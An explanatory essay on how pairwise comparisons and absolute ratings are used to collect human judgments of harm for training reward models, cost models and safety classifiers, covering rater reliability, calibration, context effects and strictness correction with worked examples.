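# Pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings for eliciting human judgments of harm

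## The two ways of asking, and what a good harm signal is

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge how harmful a piece of text is, then train software on the answers. They can ask for these judgments in two basic ways. In an absolute rating, a person judges one item on its own by giving a yes or no, a labelled category, or a number on a fixed scale. In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two items is more harmful, sometimes with "equal" as a third option. Both methods are much older than AI. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to build a measuring scale from comparisons alone.

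Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop a neighbour's dog from barking at night. Here are four invented replies, running from harmless to plainly harmful:

- A suggests a talk with the neighbour, and earplugs in the meantime.
- B recommends a gadget that gives off a loud, high-pitched noise, unpleasant to dogs, whenever the dog barks.
- C mentions that some allergy tablets make dogs drowsy, and adds that the dose is easy to get wrong and that a vet should decide.
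- D explains how to hide tablets in a piece of meat and throw it over the fence after dark, with enough in it to keep the dog unconscious until morning.

One judge, with one set of opinions, might answer five different questions about them like this:

| Question | The judge's answer |
|---|---|
| Is this reply harmful? | A no, B no, C yes, D yes |
| How harmful is it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)? | A 1, B 2, C 3, D 5 |
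| Where does it belong on a slider from 0 to 100? | A 2, B 30, C 38, D 90 |
| Which is more harmful, B or C? | C |
| Which of the four is most harmful, and which least? | most D, least A |

The last question is an example of best-worst scaling, in which a person compares several items, usually four, and picks the two extremes. This is efficient because one answer settles five of the six possible pairs, as Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ruddit*, a dataset of Reddit comments scored for offensiveness. Here the answer shows that D is worse than the other three and that B and C are both worse than A, which leaves only the order of B and C unknown.

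The yes/no answers put C in the same category as D, although the slider places them 52 points apart. The slider records the finest distinctions, but the eight points between B and C may not mean anything, since the judge might reverse their order tomorrow. The two comparative answers contain no numbers to interpret, but they also don't show whether any reply is acceptable, because comparisons lack a zero point, a place on the harm scale that separates acceptable from harmful. If D were replaced with another harmless suggestion, the judge would still have to rank some reply as the worst.

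In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each used a slider to rate the harm of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. A question about today's weather in Seattle represented 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders represented 100. The raters used their own values to place requests between those two points. The two example questions are anchor items, which have an agreed harm level and tie other scores to a fixed scale.

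### Where the answers go

Developers use the answers to train several kinds of model. A reward model learns from human judgments to score outputs, and its scores then guide the training of another model, such as a chatbot. A cost model likewise learns to score harm. Higher scores are worse, and the chatbot's training has to keep them under a limit. A safety classifier checks text entering or leaving a product and flags what looks harmful.

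Some of these uses only require ranking items by harm. A moderation team with a backlog wants to see the worst posts first, and a developer who generates four replies and keeps the least harmful doesn't need to know how harmful it is. Other uses need a cut-off. A filter has to either block a reply or let it through, and anyone reporting what share of a chatbot's replies are harmful must first decide how harmful a reply has to be to count.

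OpenAI's *Moderation* documentation describes a classifier that returns both a yes/no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each category of harm. In its example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the classifier flags only the violence category. OpenAI defines the score as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category, so content that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily more harmful than content that scores 0.6. The company also warns that customers' own rules based on the scores "may need recalibration over time", because it keeps upgrading the underlying model.

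In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) needed both an order and a cut-off. They trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible, according to a reward model, while keeping its average score from a cost model under a limit. On the cost model's scale, zero was the line between safe and unsafe. Crowdworkers first marked each reply as safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and as unsafe otherwise. Then they ranked pairs of replies to the same prompt for harmlessness and, separately, for helpfulness. The cost model learned the order from the harmlessness comparisons, through the Bradley-Terry model (which turns the gap between two scores into the chance that one item beats the other), and learned where to put zero from the safety labels.

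Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that safety labels and pairwise comparisons can conflict. A set of k replies has k labels but k(k−1)/2 comparisons, so five replies have five labels and ten comparisons. The comparisons can then push the score of a reply that people labelled safe above zero, the cut-off for unsafe, because the other replies were safer. Pandit and colleagues construct a toy example with five replies where this happens, and they train their own cost model on labels alone. I don't think this has to happen in general, because comparisons fix only the gaps between scores. A model could keep every gap and still score a whole set of safe replies below zero, though training may not produce such a model.

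### What kind of number a harm rating is

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, called a scale ordinal if its numbers give only rank, like the hardness scale for minerals. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees Celsius. The zero on an interval scale is still a convention, which is why Celsius and Fahrenheit put it at different temperatures. So even a perfect interval scale of harm would have no built-in cut-off, and someone would have to choose one.

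A five-point harm scale is at least ordinal. Whether it is also interval matters as soon as someone takes an average. Say three raters give B the ratings 3, 3 and 3, and give C the ratings 2, 3 and 5. C has the higher mean, 3.33 against 3. Now suppose the step from 2 to 3 is really three times as large as each of the other steps, so that the five points stand for 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7. B then averages 5 and C about 4.67. The order has flipped, though no rater has changed an answer. (The medians tie either way.)

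Stevens didn't want to ban such averages, because they often give useful results, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. Statisticians have disputed his whole scheme since. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson complain that people who use it to choose their statistics ignore both the early criticisms and decades of work on data analysis. For harm ratings, it is probably reasonable to average anyway and then check whether the conclusion still holds when the spacing between steps is changed. A single pairwise comparison gives only an order. Analysts can infer distances only after many people have answered, from how lopsided the votes are.

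### Same order, different numbers

Here are four more judges with the slider:

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 28.75 |
| Rater 2 | 40 | 55 | 70 | 95 | 65 |
| Rater 3 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 85 | 40 |
| Rater 4 | 10 | 55 | 25 | 70 | 40 |

Raters 1 and 2 give every reply a different rating but rank the replies in the same order, so they would give identical answers to all six comparisons. With a cut-off at 50, Rater 1 would block only D, while Rater 2 would block B, C and D. Their ratings differ almost entirely because of rater strictness, the tendency to give the same items higher harm ratings than other raters do. Subtracting 36 points from each of Rater 2's ratings brings them all within four points of Rater 1's.

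Raters 3 and 4 have the same average, so neither is stricter overall. But Rater 4 thinks the noise gadget is worse than the remark about tablets, and Rater 3 thinks the reverse. Adjusting for strictness would not remove this disagreement, because it is about harm itself.

Scores are calibrated if a given score means the same degree of harm across raters, batches, topics and time, so that one cut-off works for all of them. Raters 1 and 2 are not calibrated with each other. One person's scores can also lack calibration. Hada and colleagues mention that annotators who have just read several highly offensive comments may stop seeing moderately offensive ones as offensive. For example, a rater who has read fifty replies like D might well give C a 20.

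### Reliability, and how people measure it

Reliability is how closely results match when people judge the same items again. Researchers can compare the results with other people's judgments, the same people's later judgments, or a second batch of answers, and they measure reliability differently in each case.

The two most common statistics for agreement between people are Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Cohen's kappa takes the share of items that two raters put in the same category, subtracts the share expected to match by chance given how often each rater uses each category, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters, missing answers and numerical scales. For both, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement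 expected by chance. The ratings from Raters 1 and 2 correlate at 0.99, but their alpha is only 0.22 when the slider is treated as an interval scale, because alpha counts a difference in strictness as disagreement and correlation ignores it.

Published agreement figures for harmful text are often low. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) lists an alpha of 0.5 for toxicity labels on Wikipedia discussion comments and 0.38 among researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech. For tweets rated on a four-point toxicity scale, it lists a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, a measure related to Cohen's kappa that allows more than two raters. But *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites one hate speech study with a kappa of 0.982. It adds that complicated labelling schemes usually produce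 lower agreement than yes/no labels, and that high agreement can fairly be expected only when a question has one true answer. It places hate speech somewhere between such questions and matters of personal taste, such as a favourite flavour of ice cream.

Kappa can also be low despite near-total agreement when harm is rare, as it is in most real traffic. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), on labelling posts from Myanmar, gives the example of 100 posts of which one is hateful. One annotator finds it and the other marks all 100 as fine. They agree on 99% of the posts, but their kappa is 0.0 because they would be expected to agree on 99% by chance.

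There is much less evidence on whether people agree with themselves. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) measured how consistently individual annotators gave similar labels to similar toxic texts, and found an average of 91% among those using a single label. The team had five annotators, split into two groups, and the paper draws no statistical conclusions from the result. Outside the subject of harm, Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label them, then repeat the task months later. In every myth, the reader divided the text in much the same places but gave the segments different names. This is weak evidence about harm ratings, but it shows that part of a judgment can stay stable while the label changes.

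Split-half reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores, each computed from a random half of the answers. Hada and colleagues measured it for their 6,000 Reddit comments. Each comment appeared in eight sets of four, and six people judged each set. The researchers randomly split the answers to each set in half, scored the comments from each half, and correlated the results. Over 100 such splits, the average correlation was 0.88 for the scores and 0.86 for their ranks.

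That 0.88 and the 0.25 for tweets could come from equally noisy judges, so the gap between them doesn't show that comparisons are far more reliable. The 0.25 is for single answers, while the 0.88 is for scores that each pool about 24 answers, and pooling cancels noise. If any two single answers correlate at 0.25, the standard formula for pooled scores (Spearman-Brown) predicts a correlation of 0.89 between averages of 24.

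### When disagreement is information

Hada and colleagues avoided kappa and alpha because these measures can make a reliable result look like a failure. Suppose 100 people compare B with C, and 55 call C worse. Two people drawn at random would agree only about half the time. But if B and C are about equally harmful, a nearly even split is the right result and gives them similar harm scores. A harm score is the unobserved degree of harm that a statistical model assigns to an item based on people's answers. If another 100 people also split about 55 to 45, the finding is reliable even though the people disagree. Agreement also depends heavily on which pairs a researcher picks. Comparing A with D would produce close to 100% agreement.

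A near-even split can occur because the judges find the two replies equally bad or because they clicked at random. It can also occur because there are two camps, one sure that the gadget is cruel and the other sure that any talk of tablets is dangerous. The totals look the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would help, because members of a camp should repeat their answers, while people who find the replies equally bad should often switch.

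Absolute ratings raise the same difficulty. In the PluriHarms data, ratings varied most for requests of intermediate to fairly high harm. Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in people's values, and they found that raters with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings. Still, the personal traits they measured explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, even allowing for interactions between traits. Much of the rest comes from differences between the requests, but some could be noise.

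Scores can also be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. A score is valid if it measures what it should, which here is harm rather than rudeness or alarming vocabulary. One check is to reword a request without changing its meaning and see whether the rating changes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) does this with pairs of PluriHarms requests, treating a large difference in ratings between equivalent wordings as a sign that the rater reacted to the wording. Models can fail in the same way. In an example from Pandit and colleagues, the Safe RLHF cost model gives an unsafe score of 0.80 to a reply that suggests a locksmith and tells a novelist that nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick. They chose the example to make their case, but it's hard to see anything harmful in the reply apart from its vocabulary.

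Assuming that both formats at least target harm, the choice between them depends on which is more reliable and which is better calibrated. The more reliable format gives scores that repeat more closely for the same amount of human effort. The better calibrated format lets one cut-off work for every rater, batch, topic and month. Reliability and calibration need separate evidence, because Raters 1 and 2 would pass any test of how they order replies and still block different ones.

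## How people rate a single item for harm

The judge who put reply C at 38 on a slider had 101 positions to choose from and no clear reason to prefer 38 to 33 or 45. *The Psychology of Survey Response* (Tourangeau, Rips and Rasinski, 2000) divides answering such a question into four steps. A person interprets the question, recalls relevant information, forms a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the available answers. Psychologists have studied the last two steps the longest, mostly by asking people to judge tones, weights and lines.

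### How many levels people can tell apart

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people identified stimuli from a known set, presented one at a time. In one experiment, listeners learned a number for each of several tones. They almost never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with fourteen they made many mistakes. Their answers never carried more than about 2.5 bits of information, as much as if they had sorted the tones perfectly into six groups. The limit was about five levels for loudness and about four for saltiness. The average limit for all the stimuli that varied in only one way was between six and seven levels.

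Poor hearing doesn't explain the limit. Miller points out that a listener who can identify five high tones without error, and also five low ones, starts to make mistakes when all ten are in one series. In the experiments closest to a rating slider, people judged where a pointer stood between two marks on a line, and they could tell ten to fifteen positions apart.

If people judge harm the way they judge these stimuli, a rater can use perhaps seven levels, each about 14 points wide on a slider from 0 to 100. The eight points between B and C would then fall within a single level. Raters may be able to distinguish somewhat more levels of harm, because replies differ in many ways at once, and Miller reports that listeners could identify about 150 sounds that varied in six ways. But a harm rater has to combine all those differences into one number, so seven is only a rough guide.

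Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, explain the limit by arguing that people have no lasting internal scale. In their model, people compare each stimulus with the one before and move up or down from the answer that went with it. They make errors even when neighbouring stimuli are easy to tell apart, because they misjudge the size of the difference and traces of earlier differences distort their judgment of the current one.

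For a harm rater, this would mean that C's rating depends partly on the item rated just before it. A rater who has just given D a 90 might find C much milder and rate it 50 points lower, at 40. After giving A a 2, the same rater might find C somewhat worse and rate it 25 points higher, at 27. In the laboratory, people usually learn the right answer after each trial, which gives them a correct starting point for the next one. Harm raters usually have only their own last answer, so an error in one rating could carry over into the next.

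Brown, Marley and colleagues (2009) disputed the model in *Purely Relative Models Cannot Provide a General Account of Absolute Identification* because it does badly when the stimuli are unevenly spaced. Both sides accept that recent items affect people's answers, but they disagree about whether people also keep some long-term standards.

### The pull of the rest of the batch

Allen Parducci (1965), in *Category Judgment*, proposed a formula for the effect of a whole batch, known as range-frequency theory. People place an item according to how far it lies between the mildest and the worst item they have seen. They also tend to use every part of the scale about equally often, which pushes an item's number up when most of the other items are milder. The rating J is a weighted average of the two:

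J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, meaning its distance from the mildest item divided by the distance between the mildest and the worst. F is the share of the other items that are milder. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the examples here use 0.5. Suppose an item has a true harm of 4, and a rater meets it in two different batches:

| True harm of the items in the batch | R | F | J | Rating out of 100 |
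|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, **4**, 10 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0, **4**, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 1/5 = 0.2 | 0.3 | 30 |

With a cut-off at 50, the rater would block the item in the mild batch and allow it in the nasty one. The rater would still order the items correctly within each batch, and so would pass a reliability test in either. The rating shifts by 60(1 − w) points here, so for a rater with w = 0.8 it would shift by only 12 points.

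In *The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci reported the same pattern in moral judgments. People rated the wickedness of acts such as poisoning a neighbour's dog because it barked, and they judged an act more leniently when the other acts on the list were worse.

Both batches in the table run from 0 to 10, so anchor items at the two ends of the scale would not have prevented the shift. Such anchors hold R steady, but F can still change. The raters in PluriHarms had anchors of this kind, but Li and colleagues deliberately filled the set with borderline requests, aiming to draw 64% of it from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale and only 1% from each end. By Parducci's rule, the same borderline request should be rated higher if raters saw it among ordinary chatbot traffic, where most requests are harmless.

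Yes/no labels also depend on what other items the rater has seen. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, showed people a long series of dots and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned or offered money to stay consistent. In a version with computer-generated faces, people began to see faces as threatening that they had earlier found harmless, once threatening faces became rare. In another version, people playing the part of an ethics board reviewed research proposals. As unethical proposals became rare, they rejected proposals they would have approved earlier.

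Levari later tied this result to Parducci's theory in *Range-Frequency Effects Can Explain and Eliminate Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2022). When the worst items disappear, the middling ones move up in rank, and people's idea of "harmful" widens to include them. Hada and colleagues' worry about runs of very offensive comments is the same effect in reverse.

A company might have raters label a sample of its chatbot's replies every month while it trains the chatbot to be safer. As harmful replies become rarer, the raters widen their idea of harm, so the measured rate of harmful replies falls more slowly than the true rate. Someone who sees only the measured rate might conclude that the training has stopped working. If harmful replies became more common instead, the raters would narrow their idea of harm, and the measured rate would understate the increase.

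### Habits with the scale

People also differ in which parts of a scale they use, whatever the subject. Some favour the ends, some favour the middle, and some agree with almost any statement. Survey researchers call these habits response styles. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales Among East Asian and North American Students*, Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995) found that Japanese and Chinese students chose the midpoint more often than American students, who were more likely to choose the ends. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010) gave the same people two questionnaires with different questions a year apart and found that most of each person's style carried over. Because these habits last, they are easier to correct statistically than random error, but without a correction they look just like opinions. One rater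 might give B a 10 and C an 85 while another gives them 40 and 60, though both see the same difference between the replies.

Longer scales help only up to a limit. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal Number of Response Categories in Rating Scales*, had 149 people rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale. Scales with two, three or four points did worst on several measures of reliability and validity, and results improved up to about seven points, which is near Miller's limit. When people rated the same thing again, their answers tended to be less consistent on scales with more than ten points. The study covered customer service, so its findings may not apply to ratings of harm.

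Weng (2004), in *Impact of the Number of Response Categories and Anchor Labels on Coefficient Alpha and Test-Retest Reliability*, found that students generally gave more consistent answers when retested if every point on the scale had a verbal label than if only the two ends did. The printed numbers can also change people's answers. Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, asked people how successful they had been in life, from "not at all" to "extremely". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the matching positions, from −5 to 0. People apparently read negative numbers as failure, and the 0 at the bottom of the first scale as only a lack of success.

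In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate chatbot replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. These scores are for general quality. After each conversation, people rated safety and several other qualities separately, but only for the model they had scored highest. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings, and partly because it shows how strongly a person prefers one reply. They concede that the task is harder than ranking, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that the scores are less comparable between people.

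People's judgments differ much more when the scale has no upper limit. In *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) gave 899 Texans eligible for jury service short accounts of personal-injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, some how severely to punish it, and some set punitive damages in dollars. People largely agreed on the two rating scales, which ran from 0 to 6, but the dollar awards for a single case varied enormously.

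Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein returned to these data in *Noise* (2021) and calculated that 94% of the variation in the dollar awards did not come from differences between the cases. When they replaced each person's awards with ranks, the figure fell to about 50%. The respondents agreed moderately well about which cases were worse, but they had no shared idea of how many dollars a given amount of outrage was worth.

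### Magnitude estimation

The dollar awards resemble magnitude estimation, a method that Stevens developed for sensations such as loudness. A person gives the first stimulus any number, then gives twice that number to a stimulus that seems twice as strong. The scale has no top, so a person can always give a stronger stimulus a higher number. People start with very different numbers, so researchers have to rescale the answers before comparing them.

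In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) found that participants agreed with one another more when using magnitude estimation than when using a 100-level scale. They showed 136 people 40 tweets, half of them hateful, each with a decision by a fictional social media platform. The platform had judged the tweet correctly or wrongly, or had left it for a human moderator. Participants rated whether they agreed with the decision and how strongly, half using magnitude estimation and half using the 100-level scale. The researchers scaled each magnitude estimate by the person's largest one, so that all answers fell between −100 and 100. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78 for magnitude estimation and 0.44 for the 100-level scale.

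This is weaker evidence for magnitude estimation than it looks. The participants rated their agreement with decisions, and how strongly a person objects to the removal of a post doesn't show how harmful they found the post. Also, only the magnitude group did a warm-up task, estimating the lengths of lines, and the researchers discarded responses from people who did badly on it, which may have left a more careful group.

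The overall alpha also owes much to differences between kinds of decision, since most people approve of correct decisions and disapprove of mistakes. Within a single kind, agreement was mostly low:

| Platform's decision | Alpha, magnitude estimation | Alpha, 100-level scale |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly judged hateful | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Correctly judged not hateful | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Wrongly judged hateful | 0.39 | 0.07 |
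| Wrongly judged not hateful | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| Left to a human | −0.31 | 0.07 |

Magnitude estimation did much better on the platform's mistakes, especially when the platform missed hate speech. But each row covers only eight tweets, and the method did worse than chance on decisions left to a human. The typical answers from the two groups put the 40 cases in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98, so a developer who averages many answers and needs only a ranking would gain little from switching to magnitude estimation.

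### What raters think they are rating

Two people can use a scale in the same way but interpret the question differently. When asked how harmful an image is, one may consider the effect on themselves and the other the effect on somebody more vulnerable. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) asked 630 people to rate both effects for roughly 1,000 AI-generated images, from 0 (completely safe) to 4 (completely unsafe).

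| Average rating | Men | Women | Black raters | White raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful to you | 0.85 | 1.08 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Harmful to others | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.15 |

Every group expected the images to harm others more than themselves. The gap varied by group, so the choice of question also changes how strict one group looks compared with another. Women rated the images 0.23 points higher than men when asked about harm to themselves, but only 0.09 points higher when asked about harm to others. If a task uses only the word "harmful", each rater has to choose which of the two questions to answer.

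Raters' comments show other ways they stray from the intended question. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read 5,372 comments from a study with the same pair of questions. Some raters judged the text prompt as well as the image, although the instructions emphasised the image. Others treated a distorted face as disturbing, or as a sign of pain, where a developer would see a technical fault. An image of a man covered in red paint drew comments about blood. Agreement was lower for harm to self (0.568) than for harm to others (0.658), although the team states that people rated harm to themselves more consistently.

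Even people with experience in the subject may rate the same harm differently. In *FARSIGHT*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built and tested a tool that helps people foresee what could go wrong with an AI application. For the test, they collected 989 possible harms of four AI applications, including an email summariser and a maths tutor. Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated the harms, three to each harm. For severity, they chose one of four levels of agreement with the statement that the harm would severely affect the person concerned. The average weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood.

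Those figures are barely above chance. The task was unusually hard because the raters had to imagine events that hadn't happened, with no anchor items and no description of what "severely" meant. Participants had also proposed the harms after trying to think of the most likely and most severe ones, so there may have been few trivial harms to agree on. A kappa of 0.09 is probably a poor guide to ratings of actual chatbot replies, but it does show how low agreement can be when a scale is labeled only with words like "agree".

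### How stable harm ratings are

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test of whether harm ratings stay stable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot on human judgments, usually through a reward model. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues object that developers argue about how to combine people's answers before checking that the answers express any settled opinion.

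Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so the team used a language model to find seven pairs of requests with similar meanings. Up to 100 people rated each pair, giving 673 observations, each consisting of one person's ratings of two similar requests. The two ratings differed by 15 points or more in 240 observations (35.7%). The median rater's ratings differed by that much on 36.7% of the pairs, so a few careless people weren't responsible for the result. The study had also excluded eight people who failed attention checks.

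Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven pairs made the same request in different words:

| Pair | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees held by Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

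In the most extreme case, a rater gave the two reactor requests scores of 100 and 0. One asked for steps to override the boron controls and raise reactivity fast while ignoring alarms. The other asked for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The team thinks the rater formed these judgments on the spot from whatever words stood out.

The team also studied repeated ratings in the PRISM data, where some people had scored the same exchange more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases selected because the scores differed, with gaps of 15 to 90 points. They classified 25 as "non-attitudes", meaning the person had no real opinion to report, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. Because of how they were selected, these cases don't show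 how common the problem is. The overall rates for PRISM don't show this either, because the paper gives both 19.9% (of 683 pairs) and 54.9% (of 43,933 pairs) without reconciling them.

The greeting's scores may also have varied because people in PRISM rated replies together, up to four at the start of a conversation and two at a time after that. If people judge replies relative to one another, someone with stable tastes could give "Hi there!" 100 beside three clumsy greetings and 10 beside three charming ones.

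### Do the paired requests mean the same thing?

The 35.7% figure includes many ratings that ought to differ. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged that one request was more harmful in four of the seven pairs. In one of these pairs, both requests describe children tormenting a cat, but only one asks for injuries and a slow decline, so a rater has good reason to score it 20 points higher.

The detailed results make it possible to exclude such cases. In about 106 of the 240 observations, the rater gave the higher score to the request that the researchers also considered worse. (This relies on the definitions in the paper's appendix, which fit its tables, unlike those in the main text.) Another 82 are differences of more than 15 points on pairs that should have matched, and 31 are differences of more than 15 points in the wrong direction. The remaining 21 or so appear to be differences of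 exactly 15 points. So 17% to 20% of all observations look inconsistent, around half of the headline figure.

Even the pairs treated as equivalent may differ in harm. Li and colleagues produced the requests by having a language model rewrite each starting request at eleven intended levels of harm, and they kept at most two versions of each. Two similar requests may therefore come from the same original and differ in harm by design. The reactor pair may be one of these. Its average rating dropped by 15 points between wordings, which suggests that many raters saw the second request as milder, perhaps because "ignoring alarms" sounds more reckless than a request for more power. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and others could reasonably disagree.

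The ratings for the security pair are harder to explain. The two averages are only 1.1 points apart, yet more than a fifth of raters scored the two wordings over 30 points apart. One person gave them 93 and 12. Some raters may have trusted a "security researcher" more than someone "studying penetration testing", while others did the opposite, but random variation seems at least as likely.

A cleaner test would give the same person exactly the same request twice, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did with words and phrases rated for sentiment. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend hiding 15 to 20 such repeats per rater in ordinary rating work, at least 20 items apart. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

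### Are strict raters more consistent?

The same paper concludes, using a different measure, that inconsistent raters tend to be more lenient. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variation in the person's ratings within the theme by the variation in that person's ratings of random sets of requests of the same size. A ratio of 1 means that ratings within a theme vary as much as ratings in a random set, and a lower ratio means that they are more alike. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and across all raters the ratio and the average rating had a correlation of −0.65.

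People who rate near the top of the scale have less room to vary. Dividing by each person's own scatter corrects for the simplest form of this problem, since someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 has little scatter on any theme. But the end of the scale can still limit variation more for some themes than for others.

Two raters who would repeat every answer exactly can still have different ratios. In an invented example, a lenient rater gives the five requests in a mild theme 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the five in a severe theme 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A strict rater scores each request 40 points higher but has to stop at 100, so the severe theme gets one 90 and four 100s. The lenient rater's ratio is 0.27 on both themes, while the strict rater's is 0.48 on the mild theme and 0.04 on the severe one. The strict rater therefore looks less consistent than the lenient rater on the mild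 theme and far more consistent on the severe theme. The overall effect in PluriHarms depends on its mix of themes, which the published averages don't show.

A more basic problem is that ratings within a theme are supposed to vary. A theme like self-harm can include both a request for warning signs and a request for methods. Someone who rates the two requests 5 and 95 gets a worse ratio than someone who rates both 90, even though the first person has read them more carefully. The paper's statistical model gives some support to this concern. Of the variation in the ratio that raters' traits did not explain, about half was between themes and only about 11% was between raters. The 13.2-point gap may therefore mean that people who react to a topic as a whole give higher ratings than people who distinguish between the requests within it.

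The team also tested whether removing inconsistent raters would change yes/no labels. For each request, it repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority view, with 50 as the cut-off. According to the abstract, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. In the appendix, 17 of 150 labels flipped when only the more consistent half of the raters were drawn, and 11 flipped when only the less consistent half were. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two, but only the first 17 flips (11.3%) came from removing the inconsistent raters.

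When one group of raters is 13 points stricter than another, some flips are likely whether or not the stricter group's ratings are better. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. If their ratio partly measures strictness, a developer who used it to remove "noisy" raters would in effect lower the cut-off.

### Where on the scale people disagree

Raters agree much better about extreme cases. In the study by Li and colleagues, three plainly harmful requests included as controls averaged 92.0, and three plainly harmless ones averaged 6.6. Raters disagreed most about requests written to fall from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Individuals' own ratings of the paired requests showed a similar pattern. The same person's two ratings rarely differed much for the harmless question about Goldman Sachs, but often did for the security question, which averaged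 close to 50.

Ratings vary more near the middle of the scale partly because the average limits how much they can spread. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 average 92, their standard deviation can't exceed about 27, because there is so little room above the average, whereas it can reach 50 if they average 50. Some of the extra variation is probably real disagreement, since a question about reverse-engineering an app could come from an honest researcher or a criminal, and raters have to guess which. A cut-off near 50, like the one in the simulation, falls where ratings are least stable, so a small change in wording or in the rest of the batch can move an item across the cut-off.

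## Correcting ratings for strict and lenient raters

After collecting ratings, a developer can try to remove differences in strictness with arithmetic. The simplest method, called standardising, subtracts each rater's average from that person's ratings and divides the results by the person's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the ratings spread. It works well for Raters 1 and 2, who rated the same four replies about the barking dog:

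| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, raw | 5 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Rater 2, raw | 40 | 55 | 70 | 95 |
| Rater 1, standardised | −1.18 | −0.43 | 0.06 | 1.55 |
| Rater 2, standardised | −1.23 | −0.49 | 0.25 | 1.48 |

The method goes wrong when raters see different items. Suppose two people have exactly the same standards, but one gets a mild batch and the other a nasty one. Only one reply, in bold, appears in both:

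| | Raw ratings | Average | Standard deviation | Shared reply, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild batch | 0, 10, 20, **50** | 20 | 18.7 | +1.60 |
| Nasty batch | **50**, 80, 90, 100 | 80 | 18.7 | −1.60 |

Both people gave the shared reply a 50, but the correction moves their ratings of it more than three standard deviations apart. It also gives the reply rated 20 and the reply rated 80 the same score of zero. Dividing by the spread can distort the ratings further, because ratings of 48, 50 and 52 get the same scores as ratings of 10, 50 and 90.

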